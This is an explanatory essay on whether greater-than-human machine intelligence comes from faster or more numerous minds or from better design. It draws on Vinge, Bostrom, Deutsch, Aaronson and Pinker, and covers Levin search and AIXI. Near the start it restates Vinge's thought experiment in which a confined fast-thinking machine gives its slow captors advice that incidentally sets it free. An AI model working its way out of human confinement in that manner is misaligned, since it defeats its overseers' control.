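# Does greater-than-human machine intelligence depend on organisation or on speed?

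## What does it mean to say that intelligence depends on organisation rather than speed?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical level of machine ability at which a system greatly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this definition in *FAQ* (1998). He counted scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields, and left open how a machine would reach that level. Engineers might take a mind much like a person's and run it faster, or run a great many such minds at once. They might also build a mind with a different organisation, meaning a different arrangement of its parts, methods and internal representations, so that it can have thoughts that people cannot. Writers have disagreed since the 1990s about whether a superior intelligence needs a new organisation or whether faster or more numerous humanlike minds would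 be enough.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge drew the distinction in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), while arguing that people could not safely confine a machine smarter than themselves. Suppose you were shut in your house with a limited data link to captors who thought a million times more slowly than you. Vinge argued that, over some years of your own time, you would surely come up with advice that incidentally set you free. He called this fast thinking "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would take more than a faster clock on a human-equivalent mind. Vinge admitted that he could not say precisely what it would be like, but he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. If someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before running it fast, the result might be different.

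At the captive's rate of a million to one, those thousand years would take about nine hours of outside time. The thought experiment therefore gives the dog ample speed, and if it still fails, the cause must be how its mind is organised. Vinge put this as a question and gave no evidence. Most readers will answer "no", probably rightly, but their intuition is about dogs. It doesn't support the further assumption that people stand to some greater mind as dogs stand to people. Bostrom repeated the example in 1998 and was careful on this point. He wrote that some people think there could be minds that no human brain could match at any speed, but that the line between weak and strong superintelligence may not be clear-cut.

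Elsewhere in the same essay, Vinge argued from speed alone. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection works, whereas people can run "what ifs" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected machines that ran such simulations even faster to bring a change as radical as the one that separates people from the lower animals. But people outpace natural selection because they can imagine outcomes, and that ability comes from how their minds are organised. A difference in organisation can therefore show up as a difference in speed, which makes the two harder to separate than the example of the dog suggests.

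Alexander Chislenko, who was working on a model economy of software agents, put the thesis most bluntly in a 1998 comment on Vinge. Suppose researchers can already model the intelligence of a small insect, and forty years later they have a million times more memory and processing speed. All they will get, Chislenko wrote, is a lot of very fast insects. Anything better would need better design methods, which would have to come from slow human designers or from some automatic process of evolution. The remark about automatic evolution matters at least as much as the insect example, because it means that computation could help produce better designs as well as run existing ones faster.

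### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, Bostrom replaced the weak and strong kinds with three forms. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises them.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster, so the outside world would seem very slow to it. An accountant with such a mind could close a company's yearly books in the time it takes to drink a coffee, but the books would be no better than those of any competent accountant.

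*Collective superintelligence*, an entry in a wiki on effective altruism, defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance across many very general domains vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. Companies, governments and academic fields are familiar systems of a similar kind. They do best on work that can be divided, such as a census in which thousands of clerks each count a few streets. Adding members or organising them better improves such a system, so the "numbers" route already involves a good deal of organisation.

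Groups are also slow compared with their members. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of a shop chain. When somebody steals chewing gum, an employee can step in, but no faster than any other individual would. The company made its decisions months or years earlier, when it set up the procedures that put the employee there. But human groups may be a poor guide to machine groups. According to *machine learning futures 6* (2016), an essay on machine intelligence, people communicate at bits per second and machines at gigabits per second, so people can compute far more than they can ever tell each other, while computers can share results about as fast as they produce them.

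*Quality superintelligence*, another wiki entry, by Pablo and Leo, follows Bostrom in defining a quality superintelligence as one that is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. As an everyday comparison, a driver and a dog in the same car can both see the road map on the seat, but the dog can't use it, however long the journey lasts. Bostrom himself compares people with other animals, and people who have a particular cognitive capacity with people who lack it.

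*Superintelligence 5* restates the scheme in terms of a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes. It questions whether the collective form belongs on the list, since a crowd looks more like a way to get faster or better work than a separate way of being better. The forms also overlap in what they can achieve indirectly. Bostrom distinguished the tasks a system can do directly from those it can do by first building something else, and held that the three forms differ only in the tasks they can do directly, because any of them could eventually produce the others. A fast human-like mind might then be unable to think some thought but able to build a mind that can.

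### Why speed has a unit and organisation has none

Speed is the number of steps a machine performs divided by the time it takes. This measure works for any machine, whatever the steps are for, and it allows exact comparisons. *Superintelligence 5* gives Bostrom's figures as components ten million times faster than neurons and signals about two million times faster. Measuring speed also allows forecasts. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, largely because hardware was steadily improving. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) likewise discusses the brain's processing power, and when computers will match it, separately from how to create the software.

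Having a unit did not settle how much computing power the brain has. Vinge reported that at a workshop in August 1992, a minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion. The two estimates differ by a factor of ten million, but the disagreement is about a quantity, so better neuroscience can narrow it.

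Unlike speed, organisation has no single quantity to measure. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately would find it only a bit sooner than one. It isn't obvious how long a person of ten times the quality would take, because nobody knows what multiplying quality by ten would mean, and a mind can improve in many different ways. The technology writer Kevin Kelly makes a similar point on his website, The Technium, where he compares intelligences to symphonies, which differ in pitch, melody, colour and tempo as well as in loudness. Nobody ranks symphonies by loudness, even though it can be measured on a scale.

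Some of the dispute is about words, because there is no agreed scale of intelligence. In 1997 Bostrom asked an internet mailing list whether a human brain, or a dog's, would become a superintelligence if someone sped it up enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1997) replied in *Re: Genius dogs* that it would if intelligence means exaflops (a measure of arithmetic operations per second), but not if it means what he called smartness.

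Researchers have a partial substitute, which is to measure organisation in units of computation. A method's algorithmic efficiency is how little computation it needs to reach a given level of performance. If an old method needs 1,000 units of computation to reach a certain score on a test and a new method needs 10, the new method has a hundred times the algorithmic efficiency. This comparison works well as long as both methods can reach the score. If the old method never reaches it, however long it runs, the ratio is undefined. Vinge imagined exactly this situation for the dog, so the best available measure cannot be applied to the case that the argument is about.

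### Three different claims

"Intelligence depends on organisation" can mean several things, and people switch between them. *the super is in the equipment not the intelligence*, a forum post, sorts leading researchers' claims about superintelligence. It credits the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton with the claim that future systems will think thoughts humans could never conceive. It credits Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, with a claim about hardware: neurons fire 100 to 200 times a second while silicon runs at billions of cycles a second, and nerve signals travel at 30 metres a second while electronic ones approach the speed of light. The post labels Legg's claim "architectural transcendence". But a machine running a useless program could have the same hardware speeds, and those speeds don't support the claim about inconceivable thoughts.

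The most modest version of the thesis is that intelligence requires a minimum level of organisation, below which extra time does not help. Evidence for this would be a system whose performance on some task stays flat with ten times, then a thousand times as many steps, but rises when its design changes. In this general form, the claim is hard to deny. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophical paper, quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil's observation from 2005 that narrow systems, built for one useful function, often greatly exceed human speed. A pocket calculator, for example, multiplies faster than any accountant but cannot draft a letter, however fast it runs. The claim does not specify where the necessary level of organisation lies. Human beings may already be above it, in which case the examples of Vinge's dog and Chislenko's insects would not show how far a fast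 human mind could go.

A much stronger version of the claim is that running any mind faster, even a human one, or running more copies of it, is never enough to produce a superior intelligence. "Superior" has to mean more than "faster" here, or the claim is false by definition, as Yudkowsky's reply implies. A fair reading is that a superior mind can solve problems that the ablest people would fail to solve even with plenty of time. A single system that came to solve such problems across many fields through extra time or extra copies alone, with no change in design, would then refute the claim. No number of failures would prove the claim, but it would gain support if systems that reason roughly as people do stopped improving when given more time or copies. The same result in insects or calculators would be very weak evidence. There is also a theoretical argument against the claim, since a person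 with enough paper, time and patience could work as a universal computer, as Bostrom noted in *Genius dogs*, the 1997 message to which Yudkowsky was replying.

The remaining version of the claim is that, at the present margin, the next year of effort or the next million dollars achieves more if spent on better organisation than on extra speed. Bostrom (2009) came close to saying this in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that predates the book of the same name. He wrote that machines may have superior architectures and learning algorithms, and that these "qualitative" advantages could matter more than faster processors and bigger memories, although they are harder to forecast. He gave no measurement, but one can be made by running an old program on a new computer and a new program on an old computer, and seeing which pairing does better.

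The answer to that kind of test can change with the date and the field. Money is better spent on hardware when good methods can't be used for lack of computing power, and on design when fast machines are running poor methods. The first can be true even if organisation is strictly necessary, and the second even if enough speed would eventually be sufficient. So a finding that better programs account for most of the progress in some field does not show that speed could never have achieved the same result, and the dog example does not show what to fund.

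### Running a finished mind and forming a new one

The minds of the dog and the insects are already formed, so speeding them up doesn't change how they are organised. But computation can also be used to make a mind, as Chislenko allowed when he mentioned automatic evolution. Bostrom's 1998 text described another way to do this. With a neural network (a program loosely modelled on connected brain cells), nobody would have to program the superintelligence, because the network could learn from experience as a child does. People would supply the learning rules, and much of the network's organisation would come from what it learned.

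Today's language models work broadly in this way. A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. With further training it can answer questions, write software and work through problems. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers that set how strongly each internal signal affects the next. A large model has billions of parameters, and they are close to random before training. During training, a computer runs the model on a passage, compares its prediction with the actual text, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over a huge amount of text. Training compute is the total computation used to train the model. Inference compute is the computation the finished model uses to answer a question or do a task, normally with its parameters fixed.

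"Ten times more computing power" can mean several things. If the same model runs on chips ten times as fast, it gives the same answers in a tenth of the time. Only its serial speed, the rate at which it completes one chain of dependent thinking steps, has changed, and this is the pure case of Vinge's faster clock. If the model instead takes ten times as many steps before answering, it may reach answers it would otherwise have missed, though it is still the same model. It may also run as ten parallel copies, which produce ten attempts, and a verifier (a test, program or judge that decides whether a proposed answer is right) must then pick the good one. An agent, a model that acts in repeated steps with tools toward a goal, can use inference compute to, for instance, write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. But if the tenfold increase goes into training, the result is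 a different model, and its organisation may also differ.

The sceptical blog post *looking for a ghost in the machine* (Weird Things, 2009) pointed out that the fastest supercomputers ran at ten times the 100 trillion operations per second that Bostrom had estimated for the brain, yet none had begun to think. This was a fair objection to anyone who expected speed to be enough, but Bostrom had said that superintelligence requires both hardware and software. Machines have since learned to converse and write programs, after long training on far larger computers. Whether people attribute this progress to speed or to organisation depends on whether they count training compute as "speed" or look at what the training produced. Since both sides agree on the facts, they have a real dispute only once they say whether the extra computation ran a mind or formed it.

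The distinction between speed and organisation is less clear for human minds, because people learn as they think. A person who lived through a thousand years in nine hours would spend some of that time studying and might invent new notations and methods, so by the end their mind would not be quite the same. A language model with fixed parameters can carry lessons forward only in what it writes down, so it falls somewhere between the person and the insect.

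A fast mind could also try to design a better one. The science-fiction writer Charlie Stross, in *Re: (Ir)Relevance of Transhumanity in a Strong AI Future* (1998), thought that a weakly superhuman machine would probably produce a strongly superhuman one sooner than human onlookers expected, provided that human-equivalent minds can produce one at all. The philosopher Max More, commenting on Vinge the same year, doubted that the step from weakly to strongly superhuman would come automatically or easily. Stross's proviso needs evidence. Speed would bring the better design sooner if a human-like mind could find it after a few centuries of work, but would make no difference if such a mind could never find it.

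## Could a fast enough ordinary mind think anything a greater mind can?

Suppose an ordinary human mind runs a million times faster than normal. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so a year of that person's thinking takes about 32 seconds of outside time, and a century takes 53 minutes. One second of outside time lasts eleven and a half days for them, so they would wait more than four and a half centuries for a four-hour experiment to finish.

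Speed alone doesn't make the person smarter, because they have the thoughts they would have had anyway, only earlier. If they age as fast as they think, an eighty-year life lasts 42 minutes and contains no more thinking than an ordinary one. Anyone who expects a fast mind to be a greater one must therefore assume that it also stays alert for many subjective lifetimes. Given that assumption, an argument from the theory of computation suggests that an ordinary mind with unlimited time could reach any thought that any mind could have.

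### Twenty poodles and a Turing machine

A Turing machine is an imaginary computer that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a paper tape divided into squares that each hold at most one symbol, and a head that reads one square at a time. The machine is in one of a fixed list of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table of rules gives the action to take, which can be to write something, move one square left or right, change state, or stop. To add one to a binary number, for example, the head starts at the right-hand end. If it finds a 1, it writes 0 and moves left; if it finds a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. This turns 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve), and whoever follows the rules need not know what a number is.

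Turing also showed that one machine can do the work of all the others. This universal machine reads another machine's table of rules from its tape and follows it. Apart from their finite memory, ordinary computers are also universal, so a laptop can run a new program without new hardware. Church's thesis, named after the logician Alonzo Church, holds that a Turing machine can carry out any procedure that a person could follow mechanically. Nobody can strictly prove this, because "mechanically" is an informal idea, but most computer scientists accept it.

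This is why Bostrom could treat a patient person with scrap paper as a universal computer in *Genius dogs*, his 1997 message to a mailing list. He argued that whatever a brain or a finite superintelligence does is computable, so some program produces superintelligent behaviour and the person can run it. With enough speed, the person would get the result in a reasonable time. Bostrom assumed that the physicist Roger Penrose was wrong to argue that what a brain does is not computable, and he set aside the worry that the universe might not contain enough matter.

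The person doesn't have to be clever for this to work, which Bostrom illustrated with a recipe for genius dogs. Trainers spend a few months teaching twenty poodles to push with a paw in response to coloured lights. Engineers then upload the dogs' brains to a gigantic computer, where the dogs run back and forth along a virtual tape. The instructions are written on one side of the tape, so the dogs don't have to remember them. A bored dog will make mistakes, but twenty dogs won't all get bored at the same moment, so the output is whatever most of them chose. Any dog that disagrees gets a virtual electric shock. The program they run could be a general algorithm for intelligence or a simulation of a human genius's brain.

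Hal Finney, another member of the list, replied that Bostrom had postulated a superintelligent program and so had assumed that superintelligence already existed. Finney said a computer could run such a program far better than a pack of dogs could, but the interesting question was how hard the program would be to create.

Finney also asked who would be intelligent in this set-up. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, and concluded that following a program isn't enough for understanding. Searle's opponents reply that the understanding belongs to the whole system, not to the man. Finney wrote that, by the same reasoning, you could create a superintelligence out of fast humans or dogs, but they would not be the superintelligence themselves.

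Yudkowsky agreed and was blunter. He told Bostrom that Bostrom was wrong for much the same reason as Searle, because the program is either intelligent or not, whoever carries out its steps. He treated the question as the same kind of puzzle as whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody is there to hear it.

But Finney also asked whether someone whose mind ran a million times faster would be a superintelligence just by "applying his own native reasoning powers", which isn't only a question about words. He had argued the year before that an average person would never come up with general relativity or quantum mechanics, however long or hard they thought. He suggested testing this by giving an average person unlimited time on hard problems from Mensa, the society for people with high IQ scores.

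The next day Bostrom conceded that only the whole system would be superintelligent. He still answered yes to Finney's question about the million-fold person, but with three conditions. The person needed enough motivation and had to get by with almost no new sensory input, which Bostrom thought would probably drive them mad within a second. They also had to have been taught a universal intelligence algorithm. By requiring the algorithm, Bostrom gave up the point at issue, since Finney had asked what the person could do with their own powers.

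Bostrom's better argument was that such an algorithm might be very simple. He suggested that a person of normal intelligence who knew the basics of a programming language, given an arbitrarily powerful computer with cameras, microphones and robot arms, might need less than a week's teaching to program it to superintelligence. One possible program would simulate evolution from the conditions on Earth four billion years ago. He thought it quite possible that a smart person could discover a suitable algorithm in a few months, or even an afternoon, and that nobody had done so because it would be too inefficient to be useful in practice.

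If Bostrom was right that the program is easy to discover, Finney's complaint is much weaker, because an ordinary mind could find the program for itself. But the enormous computer would then be doing the work that the fast person was supposed to do.

### Have people already crossed the only threshold?

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, thinks no mind could be beyond us in principle. His essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) responds to the worry that artificial general intelligences (AGIs, machines with the full range of human thought) might become so good at thinking that people would be like insects to them. He argues that all thinking is computation, and that any computer with a universal set of elementary operations can emulate any other. He concludes that human brains can think anything AGIs can, within limits of speed and memory that technology can remove.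 People have used technology to help them think since they invented writing and tallying.

Deutsch had argued for this at greater length in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, quoted in the forum post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had suggested that some aspects of reality might be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replied that if we lack only speed and memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If we lack something else, then Rees must be claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch thought amounted to appealing to the supernatural.

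That reply is too quick, because something can have a perfectly good explanation that one kind of mind can grasp and another can't, as in Rees's example of quantum theory, which a chimpanzee can't understand. Deutsch can rule out a similar gap between us and greater minds only if there is a single threshold, so that a mind either is a general-purpose explainer or isn't. He does believe something like this, but he wrote that further levels were conceivable and that he only "tentatively" assumed there were none.

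In an interview titled *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Deutsch on how the claim applies to actual people. Patel cited a literacy survey that placed between 21 and 24 per cent of Americans at the lowest level, where people can't find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these people could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch answered that a difficulty so common must lie in people's software, meaning what they have learned and want to learn, and that they could acquire what is missing. He said that some of his relatives had to migrate and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak.

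Patel objected that identical twins who grow up in different families still have very similar IQ scores, which suggests that people differ in hardware. Deutsch replied that the cause could be some feature of their upbringing that nobody has thought to measure. He offered no evidence for such a feature, so Patel's argument was stronger, although a correlation between twins doesn't show what anyone could learn with unlimited time.

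Deutsch also said in the interview that an ape could have a fully human intellect if someone transferred the program from a human mind by making intricate changes to the ape's neurons. Similarly, he thought that if a person lacked some special part of the brain, for love or for mathematical insight, an artificial device could replace it by computing the same signals. But speeding up an ape's brain would still leave it with an ape's mind. Even if Deutsch is right that any brain could come to equal any other, it might need a new program or a new part to do so, and that is a change in how the mind is organised.

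The economist Robin Hanson had argued for a threshold of his own in 1998, in a comment on Vinge, who had compared people trying to understand superhuman minds to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson denied that each level of mind is incomprehensible to those below it. Theories of language, logic and computation all distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a wide range of claims, and much more restricted ones. Goldfish fail to understand us, he wrote, mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract comprehension. People are capable of it, so he saw little reason to think that describing a superior mind would require concepts people could not learn. If the details were too much for one person, a group could still manage them, as groups already do.

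Hanson was talking about whether people could follow an explanation, whereas Finney had doubted that an average person could come up with one. Many physics students learn general relativity in a year or two, but that doesn't show how long they would have taken to discover it. Both could be right, in which case people could understand a greater mind's ideas once it had explained them, but would never discover those ideas by thinking for longer.

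Even following an explanation takes more than carrying out its steps. One commenter on the forum post said that, with an endless notebook and endless time, they could probably compute a certain value of the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that nobody could ever write the number out. They still would not understand the result well enough to tell themselves a story about it. Another commenter said that in kindergarten he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic (the algebra of true and false) without knowing why he was doing it. If he had forgotten the rules, he could not have worked them out again. Someone else objected, correctly, that Deutsch treats being able to explain as more than being able to compute. But Turing's proof covers only computing, so there is no comparable proof that people can explain everything.

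Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only an intuition. He also said that he found a more level-headed picture of superhuman minds increasingly plausible, in which the self-aware part of such a mind might be no deeper than a person. That part would make decisions based on what came up from a vast unconscious organisation, much as people rely on mental processes they are unaware of, and it would seem like a human with extraordinarily good intuition. The mind as a whole would be more creative and competent than any human being.

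This picture is compatible with Hanson's threshold, because the part that makes the decisions would be on our own level. But a person still could not match such a mind just by thinking faster, because someone running at a million times normal speed would have the same kind of hunches as any other human, only sooner.

### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the psychologist Steven Pinker debated superintelligence in June 2022. Pinker thought the idea was incoherent, because intelligence is a collection of mechanisms for reaching particular goals in particular environments. Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, admitted that he had no principled definition, but he thought almost anyone would call a machine superintelligent if it said whatever Albert Einstein would say while thinking a thousand times faster.

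Aaronson wrote that this machine, given the physics of 1904, would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. (Einstein took about ten years to get from one to the other, and a thousandth of that is about three and a half days.) In a year it would have whatever thoughts Einstein would have had in a millennium at his peak. Aaronson then added fast versions of the mathematician John von Neumann, Jane Austen and others, along with thousands of copies. He expected the original humans would soon have little to do except understand and implement the results.

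Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". In the early 1950s, Einstein had declared that only a world government could save mankind from destroying itself, and Pinker saw nothing superintelligent in a machine that made such pronouncements in seconds instead of years. He also argued that the number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity. A thousandfold speed-up hardly helps with such a search, since it allows only about ten more yes-or-no choices. Success depends on the ability to look in the right places. Scientists also have to wait for experiments, however fast they think.

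Aaronson called the argument about search a "switcheroo", because his thought experiment began with a mind that was already as good as Einstein at finding shortcuts and then made it faster. This is a fair answer to Pinker, but it also shows how much the example relies on Einstein's talent. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who had taken part in the earlier discussions, illustrated this in a comment by imagining a sped-up mediocre scientist from 1910 who rejected special relativity, atomic theory and Darwinian evolution. He thought the likely result was thousands of mediocre papers and no great breakthroughs. He also doubted that anyone could be confident about how much more the fast Einstein would have produced.

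The physics blog post *Einstein-Years* (4gravitons, 2022) notes that Einstein spent his later decades on a unified theory of physics and made no useful progress. The blogger thought that Einstein's background and interests, rather than his age, were the cause. They had been right for the problems he solved, but eventually led him down a path that was no longer useful. Given a thousand years, the blogger argued, such a genius would probably run out of useful ideas. A simulated population of scientists, with new geniuses appearing over the years, would do much better in the blogger's view.

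Einstein's career is the only real evidence in the exchange. It is a single case, and it is hard to interpret because he may have run out of data as well as ideas. Physicists completed the Standard Model, their present theory of particles and forces, only after his death and with the help of experiments he never saw. Aaronson accepted that Einstein might not have achieved much more with another thousand years, but he called this a radical position and not a reasonable default.

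Mateus Araújo, another commenter, tried to work out what fast thinking could have achieved without new data. He estimated that the theoretical basis for special relativity was in place by 1862, 43 years before Einstein published it. General relativity also needed new mathematics, but no new experiments, so a fast enough thinker might have had it 53 years early. Getting both theories decades sooner would have transformed physics, but it doesn't show that a fast thinker could also have found theories that slower people would always miss.

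In July, Pinker compared superintelligence to a comic-book hero's superpowers, which anyone could recognise but which are physically impossible. Aaronson (2022), in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, responded with a more demanding standard. He now set aside memory and calculation speed, and described a mind as far above von Neumann in understanding and insight as von Neumann was above an average person. An Einstein sped up a thousandfold doesn't obviously meet this standard, since his insight is the same at any speed. To argue that a mind that met the standard was physically possible, Aaronson no longer appealed to speed, but argued that the birth canal and energy supply had limited the size of the human brain, and that it had not evolved for advanced mathematics.

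### Memory, error and lifetime

Deutsch told Patel that he doesn't quite mean "any" when he says people could run any program. People die, and some computations would take longer than the age of the universe. Much smaller computations are also impractical for a person who carries out every step themselves. Suppose a brain performs 100 trillion operations a second, and someone with pencil and paper can do one a second. They would need about 3.2 million years to work through one second of a genius's brain activity. If they ran a million times faster, it would still take a little over three years of outside time, making them about a hundred million times slower than the genius.

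If the person's ageing sped up along with their thinking, eighty years of this work by their own clock, without sleep, would get them through 25 millionths of a second of the genius's thinking. Running them faster would not increase that figure, because they would still complete the same number of steps in their lifetime.

The dogs would also make mistakes. A dog that slips once in every thousand steps has about one chance in 22,000 of getting through ten thousand steps correctly. Bostrom's majority vote would correct almost all of these slips. If twenty dogs each slipped once in a thousand steps, independently, the chance that at least half of them would slip on any given step is less than one in a trillion trillion. A misprint in the shared instructions would still mislead all of them. But somebody else designed the vote, and a dog would not come up with it by thinking faster.

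Memory is harder to judge. Paper can hold any amount of writing, but a person has to bring the relevant pieces together in their head to understand them. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Max More similarly wrote that a superfast human would still have a limited imagination and a limited ability to handle long chains of reasoning. The commenter who remembered kindergarten thought he could eventually understand anything if engineers slowly added hardware to his brain and his thoughts flowed through it seamlessly, but he doubted that this future self could explain everything to his present one. By then his brain would be organised differently, and the extra memory would be part of that difference.

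So "can in principle" holds for the programs that a person could execute with unlimited paper and time and some way of catching errors. It doesn't follow that an ordinary person who simply thought for long enough would have the same ideas as a greater mind. Bostrom's proposal about the week of programming lessons largely avoids the person's limits, because they would only have to write a short program and a machine would carry out the steps. Whether this could work in practice depends on how much computation the program would need before it produced anything intelligent.

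## How much design can raw computation replace in theory?

In October 1996, a year before the exchange about genius dogs, Hal Finney posed a thought experiment to the same mailing list. A genie gives you an infinitely fast computer with infinite memory. You program it in an ordinary language, and any program that would ever finish does so at once. Finney asked how long a typical programmer would need to write a program that could pass the Turing test (convincing human judges in typed conversation that it is a person) or, better still, a superintelligent one.

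The few people who replied thought it might take only a few days. Finney was more sceptical and asked them to name the first program they would write. He suggested taking Tierra, a program by Thomas Ray in which small "program organisms" interact and reproduce, and setting it up so that an organism could grow large only by doing something smart. He expected the result to be so messy that it would need years of study. He thought it might even contain human-level minds that nobody outside could recognise, talking to each other in fragments of code.

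When Finney repeated the question in 1997, Bostrom doubted that such a machine was logically consistent. You could give it any program and see after one second whether the program had stopped, but Turing had proved that no ordinary computer can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Finney replied that the machine doesn't exist anyway, and that the point, as with the dogs, was how hard it would be to find the method. For problems whose answers are easy to check, computer scientists had known a completely general method since 1973.

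### Trying every program

The method is Levin search, after the mathematician Leonid Levin. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, starts his explanation with two programs that might solve a problem. If you don't know which is faster, you can run both at half speed and stop when either one finds the answer. This takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. Levin search does the same with all possible programs. There are infinitely many, so they can't have equal shares of the time. Instead, a program l bits long gets 1/2^l of it. A three-bit program gets an eighth, and a ten-bit program gets 1/1,024.

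Most of these programs are useless. Some never stop, and others print "Hello World". Levin search therefore needs a fast way to check their output. Finding the factors of a large number is hard, for instance, but anyone can check a proposed answer by multiplying. If the best program for the job is l bits long and takes t steps, Levin search finds an answer in about 2^l × t steps. An ordinary computer has to run the programs in turn. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes giving each program a share of a small time budget, then starting again with a larger one. This repetition roughly doubles the total time.

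A few lines of code can thus replace any program that solves a checkable problem, including programs nobody has thought of yet. But the search time rises very quickly with the program's length, l. If the best program runs in a thousandth of a second and is 20 bits long, Levin search takes about 17 minutes to match it. At 40 bits the search takes 35 years. At 100 bits there are about 10^30 candidates, and the search takes roughly three billion times the age of the universe.

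Each extra bit doubles the computation required, so a machine a million times faster can handle only about 20 more bits in the same time (2^20 is about a million). Ordinary computer text uses eight bits per letter, so 20 bits is two and a half letters.

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, later found a way to avoid the multiplying factor. The algorithm in his *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* also searches for proofs about which programs solve the problem and how quickly, so that it can give most of its time to one good program. According to Schmidhuber, in *The New AI*, this brings the slowdown factor as close to one as you like, but adds a fixed delay that may be huge. The delay doesn't grow with the size of the problem, so it stops mattering on large enough problems, though nobody has problems that large.

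### What a bit of design is worth

The l in Levin's formula measures how much design the search has to replace. It is closely related to Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object on a fixed universal computer. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A long string of random digits usually has no description much shorter than itself. Some objects with low complexity look complicated. *The program is still there* (Silva, 2026) reports a 74.5-bit program for the first 500 terms of Rule 30, a sequence of 0s and 1s that looks chaotic.

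No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every object, but it is often possible to find a short program that produces an object, which shows that the object's complexity is at most that program's length. Even 74.5 bits would be too many for blind search, since trying every candidate at a billion a second would take about 850,000 years. Silva's search engine had a good deal of structure built in, such as ways of working backwards from the numbers to parts of the program.

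Silva's main result is that, in searches that learn about each candidate only from a score, each bit of information built into the design can at most halve the number of candidates left to try. To match a million-fold faster machine by design alone, a designer would therefore have to supply at least 20 bits of information about the problem. That is very little to write down, but the theorem doesn't establish how long a person would take to discover it. The result is from a single-author preprint and holds for the worst case, under fairly strict conditions on the problem and on how the designer reformulates it.

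The number of tries a search needs depends heavily on what the score reveals. Silva analysed programs with a number of unknown two-way settings. If there are 20 settings and the score changes only when all are right, as with a combination lock, a search needs about 524,000 tries on average. It needs 63 if the score responds to each correct block of five, and 11 if the score responds to each correct setting. In the all-or-nothing version, a solver can skip the search by reading the program's first output and calculating each setting in a few steps of arithmetic, but this solver works only on problems that fit its method.

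Evolution is a search in which partial progress counts, since a slightly better eye helps an animal even if it is imperfect. The engineer Eric Drexler reportedly used evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to produce intelligence without design. According to a summary that Finney quoted in 1997, simulating every brain since the Cambrian explosion, 570 million years ago, would take 10^38 machine instructions, which a factory-sized computer built with nanotechnology could carry out in about two years. Finney objected that brains evolve in response to the challenges around them, so the simulation would also need bodies, prey, trees and rivers. He thought this would add at least four or five powers of ten to the computation, which would turn two years into 20,000 to 200,000.

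A blind search with 10^38 steps could cover programs of only about 126 bits, even at one step each. However many steps evolution took, it produced brains far more elaborate than that because it could keep partial improvements. The estimate is second-hand and very rough, but it suggests that replacing a designer takes much less computation than Levin's formula implies, if the problem rewards partial solutions.

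Learning is another way to supply the missing bits. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) applies Levin's formula to language models that reason step by step. It shows that, for tasks with a verifier, the amount of information the training data share with the solution limits how much training can speed up the search. Thirty shared bits allow a speed-up of about a billion times. One example in the paper is finding the largest solution of x³ + 5x² − 74x + 120 = 0. A standard theorem of algebra implies that any whole-number solution must divide 120 exactly, so a model that has learned the theorem has 32 candidates to test instead of infinitely many.

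### An agent with unlimited time

Levin search doesn't help when nobody can write the verifier. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) points out that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because those problems are hard even to specify exactly. He proposed a mathematical agent called AIXI, which he had first described in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000).

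In each cycle, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a number called the reward. AIXI has no built-in description of its world, so it considers every computable world that fits what it has observed so far. It gives each one a weight that halves with every extra bit in the program that describes it. It then works out which plan would bring the most reward on average across all these worlds, takes the first step of that plan, and starts again.

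The weighting is a form of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more belief. Given 2, 4, 6, 8, AIXI assigns a high probability to 10 coming next. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8 but continues with 58, and it gets less weight because it takes longer to write down.

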